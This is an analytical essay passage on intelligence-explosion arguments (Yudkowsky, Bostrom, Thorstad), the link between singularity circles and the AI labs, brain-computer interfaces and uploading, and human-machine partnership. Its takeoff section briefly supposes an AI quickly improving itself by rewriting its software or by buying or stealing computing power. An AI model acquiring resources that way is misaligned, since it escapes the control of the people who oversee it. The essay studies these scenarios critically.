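Yudkowsky set out three cases. In the "fizzle", each further gain in intelligence requires exponentially more computing, so using intelligence to improve itself soon yields almost nothing. Even millions of artificial geniuses would achieve little more than one. In the "combustion", which he attributed to Hanson, AI gradually takes over more of the world's thinking and the whole economy grows faster, perhaps doubling in between a month and a year. In the "explosion", an AI quickly gets large returns by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computing power, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

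The reactor comparison helps separate the size of a return from the delay before it arrives. A loop with large returns can still be slow if an essential part of each return arrives late. Yudkowsky still believed in the explosion, but he presented it as an open problem that people should try to settle by writing down competing theories and checking them against history.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, offered a simpler formula in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the effort doubles the rate only if the difficulty stays the same. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and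 fast if it takes minutes, hours or days.

Bostrom added a reason to expect effort to jump. At first people supply nearly all of it. At what he called the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and from then on every gain in intelligence also increases the effort. Resistance would have to rise just as fast to keep the pace steady. Bostrom thought it might well be low at that stage, for example if the system could acquire more hardware or read more of what people have written. He concluded that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive.

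The formula frames the disagreement but does not resolve it, because nobody can measure recalcitrance except by seeing how much progress a given effort produces. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* finds evidence on both sides. In many industries, costs fall steadily as total production rises, which might suggest that recalcitrance falls with effort. But those falling costs also reflect technical progress elsewhere, and in many other cases people who keep optimizing the same system get diminishing returns.

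### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that these arguments give far too little support to the claim that self-improving machines will become vastly more intelligent than humans through a long period of accelerating growth. He considers the claim extraordinary, so he thinks its defenders owe strong evidence for it, and he gives several reasons to expect the growth to slow instead.

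One objection to the intelligence explosion hypothesis is that good ideas get harder to find. Transistor density on chips kept doubling for decades, but each doubling came to require many times more researchers. Another is that a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, so a machine that speeds up nine steps out of ten will soon be limited by the tenth. Physical limits on chips and energy also constrain progress. Finally, enormous increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing to gain rating points at a steady rate.

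Thorstad then looks for arguments strong enough to outweigh these reasons, and finds none in Chalmers or Bostrom. Chalmers's argument needs something like a proportionality thesis, on which an increase in a designer's intelligence yields at least a proportional increase in the intelligence of what it can design. The thesis may hold for a step or two, but that is no evidence that it holds for a hundred. Bostrom's examples of low resistance to improvement have a similar problem, since an AI that gains a great deal by reading the whole internet can't repeat that gain.

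The best reply is that diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration. If every doubling of performance takes twice as much research as the last, human progress slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing, which it can do only gradually. A workforce of AI systems could double whenever its own discoveries halved the cost of running it. Thorstad's evidence about ideas comes from a world in which better ideas didn't create more researchers, so it measures how quickly research gets harder but not how fast AI researchers would progress. Whether the workforce would grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty depends on numbers that the historical cases don't provide.

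A defender can also make a weaker claim: even if all of Thorstad's limits apply, the shorter explosion that Chan and colleagues consider could transform the world before it stopped. This reply works, but it gives up the long period of accelerating growth that Thorstad attacks, and it doesn't answer his point about the slowest step, such as a long training run. After Thorstad, nobody can reasonably treat the third premise as established by argument alone. Supporting it requires measurements of how much AI research speeds up when AI does more of it.

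### From mailing lists to laboratories

When Chalmers wrote in 2010, academics had largely ignored the idea for 45 years. He noted that most discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books, and at Singularity Institute workshops. In the 1990s Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had all written to a mailing list run by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists in California. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a seed AI, but he soon decided that a self-improving AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to research on how to make one safe.

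Yudkowsky's early forecasts were poor. In 1996 he used trends in hardware to predict a singularity by 2021, in an essay he later marked obsolete. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of his record, finds dramatic and seemingly overconfident beliefs about technology at each stage of his career. The idea spread anyway. Thousands of people followed his 2008 debate with Hanson as it happened, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, whose author was one of them. Chalmers began working on the subject because he was invited to the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit, and his article drew 26 responses. By 2012, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were studying the question and Cambridge had just launched a centre of its own, according to *The Singularity Overview and Framework*.

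The summits also attracted people who wanted to build the machines. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz reports that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, used the 2010 summit to meet the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel then put money into their new company, DeepMind. In 2014 Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's book and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in 2015 he and Altman helped to found OpenAI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in human-level AI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This is only one man's account, but it fits the order of events. People read warnings about an intelligence explosion and later founded companies whose work might cause one.

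For years the laboratories spoke of building general intelligence and treated self-improvement as a possible consequence, but by 2025 it had become a goal with a target date. That October, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he allowed that the company might fail completely. Smaller companies have been founded to pursue self-improvement directly. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had worked on AI chip design at Google, launched Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to have AI design the chips that later AI will run on. Another start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, is named after the goal. Such goals show what companies want and what they can persuade investors to fund, which is weak evidence that the goals are achievable.

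The paper by Chan and colleagues in September 2026 is better evidence of how far opinion has moved, because some of its authors are university researchers with no product to sell. Chan and colleagues treat an explosion as possible, not certain, and argue that governments should prepare for it now. By contrast, in 2008 Hanson could argue against Yudkowsky that the vast majority of AI researchers would never have estimated such rapid growth.

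## Merger by brain implant and uploading

Two of OpenAI's founders, Musk and Altman, have also founded companies that aim to connect human brains to AI. Both argue that machines will surpass people anyway, so people should join them. In the 1980s, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described how a person might move into a machine completely.

### Moravec's operation

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined brain surgery on a patient who stays awake throughout. A robot surgeon opens the skull, measures the outermost layer of brain cells with very fine sensors, and writes a program that behaves just as that layer does. The patient holds a button that switches between the living tissue and the program. If the patient notices a difference, the surgeon adjusts the program. Once the patient no longer notices any, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the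 tissue and starts on the next layer. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer.

Moravec believed the patient would survive, because he thought a person is a pattern of activity and not the matter that carries it. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is mere jelly." The mind could then move to faster hardware and keep a spare copy in case of accidents.

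Moravec's operation is still far out of reach. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines how each neuron behaves. The closest thing to his replacement parts in ordinary medical use is the cochlear implant, which does the work of part of the ear rather than part of the brain.

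### Kurzweil's timetable

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted dates for the merger based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to this law, each generation of an information technology helps engineers build the next, so its power grows exponentially. His main evidence was that the amount of calculation a dollar buys had kept multiplying for a century, through five kinds of hardware from electromechanical machines to silicon chips. Whenever one kind reached its limits, another took over.

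Each later date in Kurzweil's timeline depends on the steps before it. He put the brain's computing power at about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010 and thousand-dollar computers by about 2020. He also expected better scanners to show scientists how the brain works, allowing them to write software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He predicted that a machine would pass for a human in conversation by 2029.

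Electronics would also keep shrinking, until robots the size of blood cells could travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with neurons. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects such devices to connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. The biological part of such a mind would stay the same size while the artificial part kept growing, and by 2045 people would have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. On this view, people would become superintelligent themselves rather than be surpassed by superintelligent machines.

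The predicted dates for three of these steps have passed. The first step came about a year late, when Japan's K computer passed 10 quadrillion calculations a second in November 2011. The second fell far short. A graphics card that cost about a thousand dollars in 2020 could do tens of trillions of standard arithmetic operations a second, hundreds of times too few, though the gap is smaller if one counts the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use.

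The third step failed in the most interesting way. By the mid-2020s, software could hold a human conversation, but it came from training on text, not from studying the brain. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people talk by text for five minutes with a human and a program, then say which was which. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, to be the human 73% of the time. This result makes Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 look much better than it did in 2005. It doesn't yet settle the forecast, because the rules of his public bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor call for interviews lasting hours.

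The success of AI developers lends less support to Kurzweil's forecast of merger. He expected people to reach human-level AI by learning how the brain works, which would also have helped them connect machines to it. Developers took a different route, so their success is weak evidence of how soon anyone could connect a neocortex to the cloud.

Kurzweil's wider forecasting record is mixed, and he has rated it more highly than independent reviewers have. He reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to assess the predictions for 2009 independently in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), and they judged fewer than half correct. When he repeated the exercise in 2020 with predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half plainly wrong.

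The weakest part of the timetable is the assumption that brain interfaces will improve about as fast as computers. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording (2011), in *How Advances in Neural Recording Affect Data Analysis*, found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, it would take about seventy years to get from Neuralink's implant, which has about a thousand electrodes, to a device with a million. Kurzweil could answer that a new kind of hardware will take over, as happened repeatedly in computing. His dates therefore depend on a replacement for the electrode, which three of the companies described below are trying to develop.

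### Why Musk and Altman want a merger

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016. *Wiring the Brain for AI* quotes him as saying, when he presented the company's plans, "Even under a benign AI, we will be left behind." In his view, a fast enough interface would give people the option of keeping up. He has long argued that anyone with a phone is already partly a machine, and that the connection is the slow part, since people can read quickly but have to answer with two thumbs.

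Musk said in 2024 that an AI able to communicate at terabits per second would get bored waiting for people who manage a few bits, and that for the AI it would be "like talking to a tree" (Fortune, 2024). Neuralink's long-term goal is therefore to help people communicate faster, though a faster connection would not by itself make anyone think faster.

Musk also has a political reason. In an interview described in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that after one primate species became much more intelligent than the rest, the others ended up in small corners of the world, some of them in zoos. He wanted Neuralink to bring about a "democratization of intelligence", so that no single party would monopolise it.

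Altman predicted conflict between rival species in his 2017 essay, but he wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He did not think people could avoid the choice by stopping research, because he believed science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. He thought people could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control, or work out what a successful merge looks like.

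Altman's argument for merging, unlike Musk's, depends on the machines wanting to dominate. If developers could build superintelligent systems without that ambition, Altman's reason for merging would disappear, but Musk's worry about being left behind would remain. Altman's argument also depends on the merged beings cooperating with one another, yet people already share a species and a brain design and still fight wars.

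Some people who did not found these companies have reached a similar conclusion. The commentator's essay *Humanity's Next Leap*, in Hyperdimensional, says it is hard to imagine people keeping their collective grasp on the world without new technologies besides AI, and predicts that one of these will be a faster fusion of people and machines. By contrast, Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even Altman's good outcome would mean the extinction of humanity, since people would survive only by becoming something else. That criticism is right if "humanity" means a biological species, but if it means the people themselves, the criticism is right only if they would no longer exist after the change.

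### Electrodes in the brain

Neuralink is the furthest along of the companies with this ambition. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had surgery in Phoenix on January 28, 2024, and the journalist Ashlee Vance describes the operation in a cover story for LIFE. A surgeon removed a circular piece of skull. A robot then sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. The electrodes are close enough to neurons there to pick up their electrical signals. The implant is about the size of a quarter and fills the hole in the skull.

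The implant sends the signals wirelessly to a computer, where software learns which patterns go with which intended movements. Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, had been using a stick in his mouth to tap a screen. With the implant he could move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

A few weeks after the operation, some of the threads pulled back out of his brain. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* recounts that Neuralink's engineers had to change their algorithms to restore his control of the cursor. The company later changed its methods. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's announcements, reports Neuralink's own figure of better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants. Neuralink also says it has recorded no serious adverse events caused by the device.

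The number of participants has grown from 12 in September 2025 to 21 in January 2026, according to Reuters, and to more than 30 by late November. The trials are in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. Participants have played video games, written code, drawn pictures and typed at up to 40 words a minute, and one has fed himself with a robotic arm. Another trial aims to restore speech by generating a voice from brain activity.

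Participants had also produced more than 50,000 hours of recordings by October 2026, including over 9,000 from Arbaugh. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which the company applied a decoding model trained on one participant to another, leaving 99% of its weights unchanged. It still worked better than the second participant's existing decoder. The result so far comes from only one pair of people, but if it holds for others, new users might need much less training, which would be important for any mass product.

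On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, named LINK (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is a large late-stage study meant to show a regulator that a device is safe and effective. This one is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement. Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that the approval covers the trial and not the sale of the implant. He also stresses that the device gives patients another way to use a computer but does not cure paralysis or restore natural speech.

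This is progress in medicine, and some participants have regained a good deal of independence, but it has been much slower than Musk predicted. In 2019 he hoped to have implants in people by the end of 2020, three in the motor area and a fourth to carry sensation back to the brain. In July 2024 he predicted a thousand patients by 2026, about thirty times the number Neuralink reached. He also said Blindsight, an implant meant to give blind people sight by stimulating the visual cortex, would be in a person before the end of 2025, but Clubic found that the company had tested it only in monkeys.

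Neuralink has not shown that an implant can make a healthy person more capable. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment* quotes Musk as saying that implants will one day augment "intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically". The human trials so far test whether people can regain abilities they have lost. The motor implant also mostly carries information from the brain to the computer, whereas the kind of merger Kurzweil describes needs at least as much to travel the other way.

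### Ultrasound, proteins and magnetic particles

Electrodes have limits that better engineering may not remove. They detect only nearby neurons, and current implants reach just a few millimetres into the brain. Going deeper risks damaging tissue, and scars can weaken the signal over time. An implant usually covers only one area of the brain, so a device that moves a cursor can't simply decode speech as well. Implantation also requires opening the skull, which few healthy people would agree to.

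Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. It hopes to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", a phrase that appears in Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). Its scientific founders explained the approach to the author of Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, and it would work roughly like this:

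1. Neurons acquire a new protein, presumably through a gene therapy that carries the instructions for making it.
2. The protein responds to what the neuron is doing in a way that changes how the cell reflects sound.
3. An ultrasound device sends sound waves into the brain and picks up the echoes. At first it might rest on the membrane around the brain, and later perhaps outside the head.
4. Software works out from the echoes what the neurons are doing.

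Ultrasound might also send information into the brain, since it can alter the activity of neurons. It travels many centimetres through tissue, so a single device could cover almost the whole brain. It can pick out details about a tenth of a millimetre across, but that is still several times wider than a typical neuron's cell body, which is one reason the founders want the proteins.

Most of this technology is not ready for medical use. No current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and Core Memory puts the cost of an adult dose at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Two of Merge's founders had used ultrasound chips to image patients' brains at a nonprofit, Forest Neurotech, but when Merge launched, it had no human results for ultrasound combined with proteins.

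Another company, Aleph, is working on the version that stays outside the head, which is still at an early stage. In June 2026 it published what it believes is the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain, made with ultrasound through an intact skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) explains that active neurons draw more blood, so a map of blood flow can show where the brain is working. The company estimates that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, which is enough to control a cursor but not to read thoughts that involve many areas at once. Aleph's image shows only blood vessels, though, and nobody has yet used it to control anything. Blood flow also lags behind the neurons by a second or more, which is slow for a device meant to keep up with AI.

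OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that AI will speed up Merge's research and interpret users' intentions from limited and noisy signals. OpenAI's chief executive co-founded Merge, the company it is investing in, though OpenAI describes his role there as personal. The larger difficulty is timing, since Merge says it is thinking "in decades rather than years", while OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If both schedules hold, automated AI researchers will exist long before people can merge with AI. Advocates of merger could hope that AI will speed up the neuroscience, but then, at the most dangerous stage, people would depend on AI that they had not merged with.

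In September 2026, Kurzweil became a product and vision adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old company that has raised $27 million and is developing a different replacement for the electrode. Patients would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, much like allergy medicine, and a cap containing magnetic coils would control the particles inside the brain to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company is experimenting on mice and that the cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. Subsense intends to start with medical uses such as treating Parkinson's disease and sell to consumers later, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Subsense*.

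Subsense's product only partly matches Kurzweil's forecasts. In 2003 he called nanobots "a significant improvement" on surgical implants, which Subsense (2026) quotes in announcing his appointment. But Subsense's particles are not robots, and they depend on the cap to direct them. Kurzweil advises on the product's long-term future, so his appointment shows what he finds promising but adds no evidence that the product works. Neuralink took about eight years from its founding to reach its first patient, and nearly three more to get approval for a pivotal trial. Subsense, which was still working with mice in 2026, would have to move much faster to link healthy people's brains to the cloud in the early 2030s.

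### Would the person survive?

An electrode that reads the motor cortex leaves the rest of the brain alone, so nobody doubts that Arbaugh is still the same person. With uploading, or any merger in which machine parts gradually take over the brain's work, the patient might die and a convincing copy might continue in their place, even if the technology were perfect.

Chalmers argued for gradual replacement in his 2010 article. He imagines that doctors replace 1% of a man's brain every month with circuits that do exactly the same job, until none of the original is left after 100 months. It is hard to believe that the man dies in any particular month, since people survive strokes that destroy more than 1% of the brain. If he survives every month, the person at the end is the man who began the process.

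A critic might say that the person's body and behaviour remain but his consciousness has faded away. Chalmers finds this implausible because the circuits would preserve the person's beliefs and judgements. Halfway through the process, the person would insist that he saw bright colours while seeing faint ones. He would be badly wrong about his own experience even though nothing had gone wrong with his reasoning.

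A familiar weakness of the argument is that many harmless steps can add up to a big change. A heap of sand is still a heap after losing one grain, but it eventually disappears if someone keeps removing them. The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that this applies to people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons replacing more and more of his cells until the result was a copy of Greta Garbo. He thought that in the middle of the range there would be no fact about whether the person was still Parfit. Chalmers's case is easier, since the man's memories and character stay the same throughout, but Parfit's still shows that surviving each small step doesn't guarantee surviving them all.

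The philosopher Susan Schneider argues against the idea, shared by Moravec and Kurzweil, that a person is a pattern. In *Artificial You* (2019), she discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man has his brain scanned and copied into an artificial body. The scan works, but he finds that he is still in his old body and still ill, while the copy goes off to live his life. Both have his pattern, but they cannot both be him, because they are two people and he is one. She concludes that having the right pattern is not enough to make someone the same person. If the scan had destroyed his brain, he would have died, and the copy would still not have been him.

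Defenders of uploading can reply that survival requires a continuous process as well as a pattern. The copy in the novel lacks that continuity, but the man in Chalmers's example has it, since most of his brain carries on as before at every moment. On this view, a person could survive gradual replacement but not a quick scan. It is unclear, however, how slow the replacement must be. If a hundred months is slow enough, it is hard to see why a hundred minutes would not be, yet a replacement that takes a fraction of a second looks very much like destroying the brain and starting a copy.

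In 2005, Kurzweil admitted that a perfect copy of him would not be him, since he would still be there, and that gradual replacement ends with the same thing as copying. He answered that the body constantly exchanges its own matter, so everyone already undergoes gradual replacement. This shows that a person doesn't have to keep the same atoms. But the body replaces its molecules with others of the same kind, so his answer doesn't show that silicon can do whatever living cells do to sustain a mind.

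Parfit himself took the more radical view that identity is not what matters. He thought people should care whether someone in the future has their memories, intentions and character through the right kind of cause. In his view, if two people do, that is at least as good as if one does, even though neither is strictly the original. Anyone who accepts this can upload without deciding whether the upload is them. Many people can't accept it, and the man left behind in the novel would take little comfort in knowing that his copy was healthy.

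Schneider has another objection, which applies even if gradual replacement is safe. The argument for replacement assumes that the new parts do the same job as the old ones, but people would merge with AI to get parts that do much more. Someone who multiplies their intelligence a millionfold, as Kurzweil hopes, has not preserved their pattern. Defenders can say that children also change enormously as they grow up, yet remain the same people. But those changes take years, and an upgrade could alter more of a mind in an afternoon.

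Experiments may not settle the matter. Schneider proposes testing whether a chip can support consciousness by replacing a small part of someone's brain with one and asking the person whether any experience is missing. The button in Moravec's operation is a similar test. Both have the same flaw, because a device that reproduced everything the tissue did would also reproduce the patient's report that nothing had changed, even if some experience had been lost. A complete upload would likewise remember the patient's childhood and say that it had survived, whether or not it had.

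Schneider advises humility about questions nobody knows how to answer, and prefers devices that work alongside healthy brain tissue to those that replace it. This advice would allow Neuralink's implant and much of what Merge Labs and Subsense propose, but would rule out giving up the biological brain, which Chalmers thinks people would probably have to do eventually.

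## Merger by partnership and hybrid societies

People can also combine with machines by dividing work with them, without changing the brain. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) borrowed his term for this partnership from biology, where symbiosis means two unlike organisms living in close union. His example was the fig tree and the only species of insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the tree's ovary, so the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree to eat.

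Licklider wanted people and computers to work together on a problem while it was still taking shape. In 1960, users had to define a problem completely, hand it to a programmer and wait. He illustrated the delay with a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and gets a long sheet of numbers next week, after the battle is over.

### Licklider's working day

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider kept a record of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: searching for information, calculating, plotting graphs and telling an assistant how to plot more. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures, then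 saw the answer in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he chose what to work on largely by how much clerical labour it would take.

He studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but his figure suggests both the promise of a partnership and its limit. If a machine had done the clerical 85% instantly, he would have worked between six and seven times as fast. To go any faster, he would have needed the machine to take over some of the thinking that made up the remaining 15%.

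In his proposed division of labour, people set the goals, form hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations that no program covers. The computer turns the hypotheses into models, tests them against data and does the routine work between decisions. He distinguished this from systems that engineers had meant to automate completely but couldn't. The people left in those systems do whatever the machines can't, and are there "more to help than to be helped".

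Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. From this he figured that there were about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Good also saw the partnership as a transitional stage.

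### Engelbart's loop

Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) wrote the plan for the laboratory that Hanson would use as a cautionary example. He proposed improving a whole system made up of a trained person and that person's tools, language and methods. Someone born with ordinary abilities but raised far from modern cities couldn't drive through traffic or request a library book, because they lack the equipment, concepts, procedures and practice. He concluded that intelligence is probably not what limits most people's effectiveness, and that improving one part of the system would lead to improvements in the others.

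He pictured an architect at a screen three feet across, designing a house on a hillside while the computer works out that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. In a longer fictional scene, a guide called Joe says that three people working through linked computers are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without them, though this figure is part of the story, not a measurement. Joe also expects computers to change how groups work even more than how individuals do, an idea that reappears in the 2026 version of merger.

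Engelbart recommended helping computer programmers first. It is easy to check whether a program works, so researchers could tell whether their tools were helping. The researchers were also programmers themselves, which allowed what he called a "basic regenerative feature":

1. A group of four to six people builds tools that make programming easier.
2. They use those tools in their own research, which consists largely of programming.
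3. Now more effective, they build better tools and use those in turn.

They were to pursue quick, rough gains first and use them to reach the harder ones. If a year or so passed without obvious gains, they were to adopt more scientific methods.

This is recursive self-improvement with people in every round. Yudkowsky was right that the tools left the engineers' brains unchanged, but Engelbart expected the gains to come from everything around the brain. The more serious difficulty is that each person has to learn each new method, whereas a company that improves an AI model can copy the improved version as often as its chips allow. A loop with people in every round can therefore keep improving for decades without becoming fast.

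### Vinge's hope for a safer route

In 1993 Vinge urged researchers to take intelligence amplification as seriously as AI. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, software to help groups reach decisions, and decision aids that users could guide as well as consult. He thought the Internet, as a combination of people and machines, was advancing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else.

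Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but he gave up that hope in the same paper. He was sure only that it might give people more options. Amplification keeps people involved, and he saw people as part of the danger. Humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly, and he thought a mind built from nothing might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon". He also warned that in politics, software for running meetings would enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

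To argue that amplification was the easier route, he cited the biologist Lynn Margulis, who saw cooperation between species as a major force in evolution. The latest version of the idea also draws on her work.

### Organisms that fuse

Mitochondria, which supply animal and plant cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside another cell. Few biologists accepted this when Margulis argued for it in 1967, but genetic evidence later confirmed it. The origin of mitochondria is an example of symbiogenesis, the formation of a new kind of organism by the fusion of older ones.

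Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher, gives symbiogenesis a central place in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He argues that life becomes more complex largely because simpler things join together, and that people and their technology continue the process. Some of his evidence comes from an experiment in artificial life, which Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) describe in *Computational Life*. In its main version it works like this:

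1. A computer fills a "soup" with many thousands of short strings of random code.
2. It picks two strings, joins them end to end and runs the result as one program, which can overwrite its own text.
3. It separates the two halves, returns them to the soup and picks another pair.

After enough rounds, a string tends to appear that writes itself over its partner, and its copies spread, even though nobody wrote a program that copies itself and nothing in the set-up rewards copying. This happens even when the researchers switch off random mutation, so the new programs must come from existing strings acting on one another and on themselves. The programs keep getting more complex afterwards. In one very simple programming language, however, the team never saw self-copying programs arise, although such programs are possible in it.

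Earlier researchers had come close to this result. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes Tierra, in which Ray let the descendants of a self-copying program he had written compete, and work by Koza, who found that random search could turn up self-copying programs. If chance finds such programs easily, their appearance is weaker evidence for the power of combination. *BFF* (2026), a later paper on the same experiment, thanks a colleague for raising the issue of how fast random search finds them.

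The experiment makes it more believable that complexity can grow without a designer or a goal. But it involves no intelligence and no people, so any conclusion about merger depends on the analogy with living things. That analogy is less reassuring than it sounds, because the bacteria that became mitochondria survived as a component of another cell. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, and the cell's nucleus holds the instructions for nearly all the proteins they use.

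The partnerships also differ in how the partners reproduce. A mitochondrion gets into the next generation only if the whole cell does, so both benefit from the same outcome. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified this dependence as a common feature of the major transitions in evolution, after which things that once reproduced separately can do so only as part of a larger whole. People and AI agents can still multiply separately, since a company can make a million more copies of an agent without adding any people, and people can have children without any agents.

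### The argument of 2026

In their *Science* essay, Evans and colleagues apply this way of thinking to the intelligence explosion. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is not a single quantity. It has many dimensions and depends on relationships, and "human-level" intelligence is an unclear idea because people's intelligence is already partly collective.
2. Earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of social life and not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime.
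3. Language models learn from the written record of that social life, so they carry social intelligence into machines.
4. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, develop internal debates when developers reward them only for being right. Good reasoning is therefore social even within one mind.
5. The way to more powerful AI is therefore to build richer societies of agents, not one colossal model.
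6. Those societies will be mixed, with eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents and eventually trillions.

They illustrate the second step with a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. The system as a whole was more intelligent than he was. For the fifth step, they imagine an agent that meets a hard problem, copies itself, gives each copy part of the work and combines the results. A copy that gets stuck could do the same. They see early signs of such a society in OpenClaw, a platform for building agents that stay active on a computer, and Moltbook, a social network where agents interact.

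The history in the second step is weaker evidence than it looks. The human brain has hardly changed in the few thousand years since people invented writing, so better organisation was almost the only way for people to become more capable. AI developers can also build a better model, so this history is little help in predicting what happens when the brain is software. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about Hanson's economic data.

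The claim about primates is also in dispute. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 species and found that diet predicts brain size better than sociality does. Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, but the case for linking primate intelligence to group size relies largely on brain size data.

The fourth step has the most direct evidence, and two of the essay's authors helped to produce it.

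### Debates inside reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary models. The ordinary models included close relatives of those two that had not had the extra training in reasoning. Another AI model then counted four conversational behaviours in the written working: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them.

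The reasoning models did much more of this. After controlling for the problem and length, DeepSeek-R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary relative's to include questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to include a shift in perspective. Both were more common in its working on harder problems. On one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices in DeepSeek-R1's working, including a sceptical checker. The ordinary model used a single voice and got the answer wrong.

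This comparison can't show that the conversation caused the better answers, so Kim and colleagues intervened directly. In a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, they used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They picked one that becomes active on words like "Oh!" when a speaker in a conversation reacts with surprise. They then gave the model 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be solved as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

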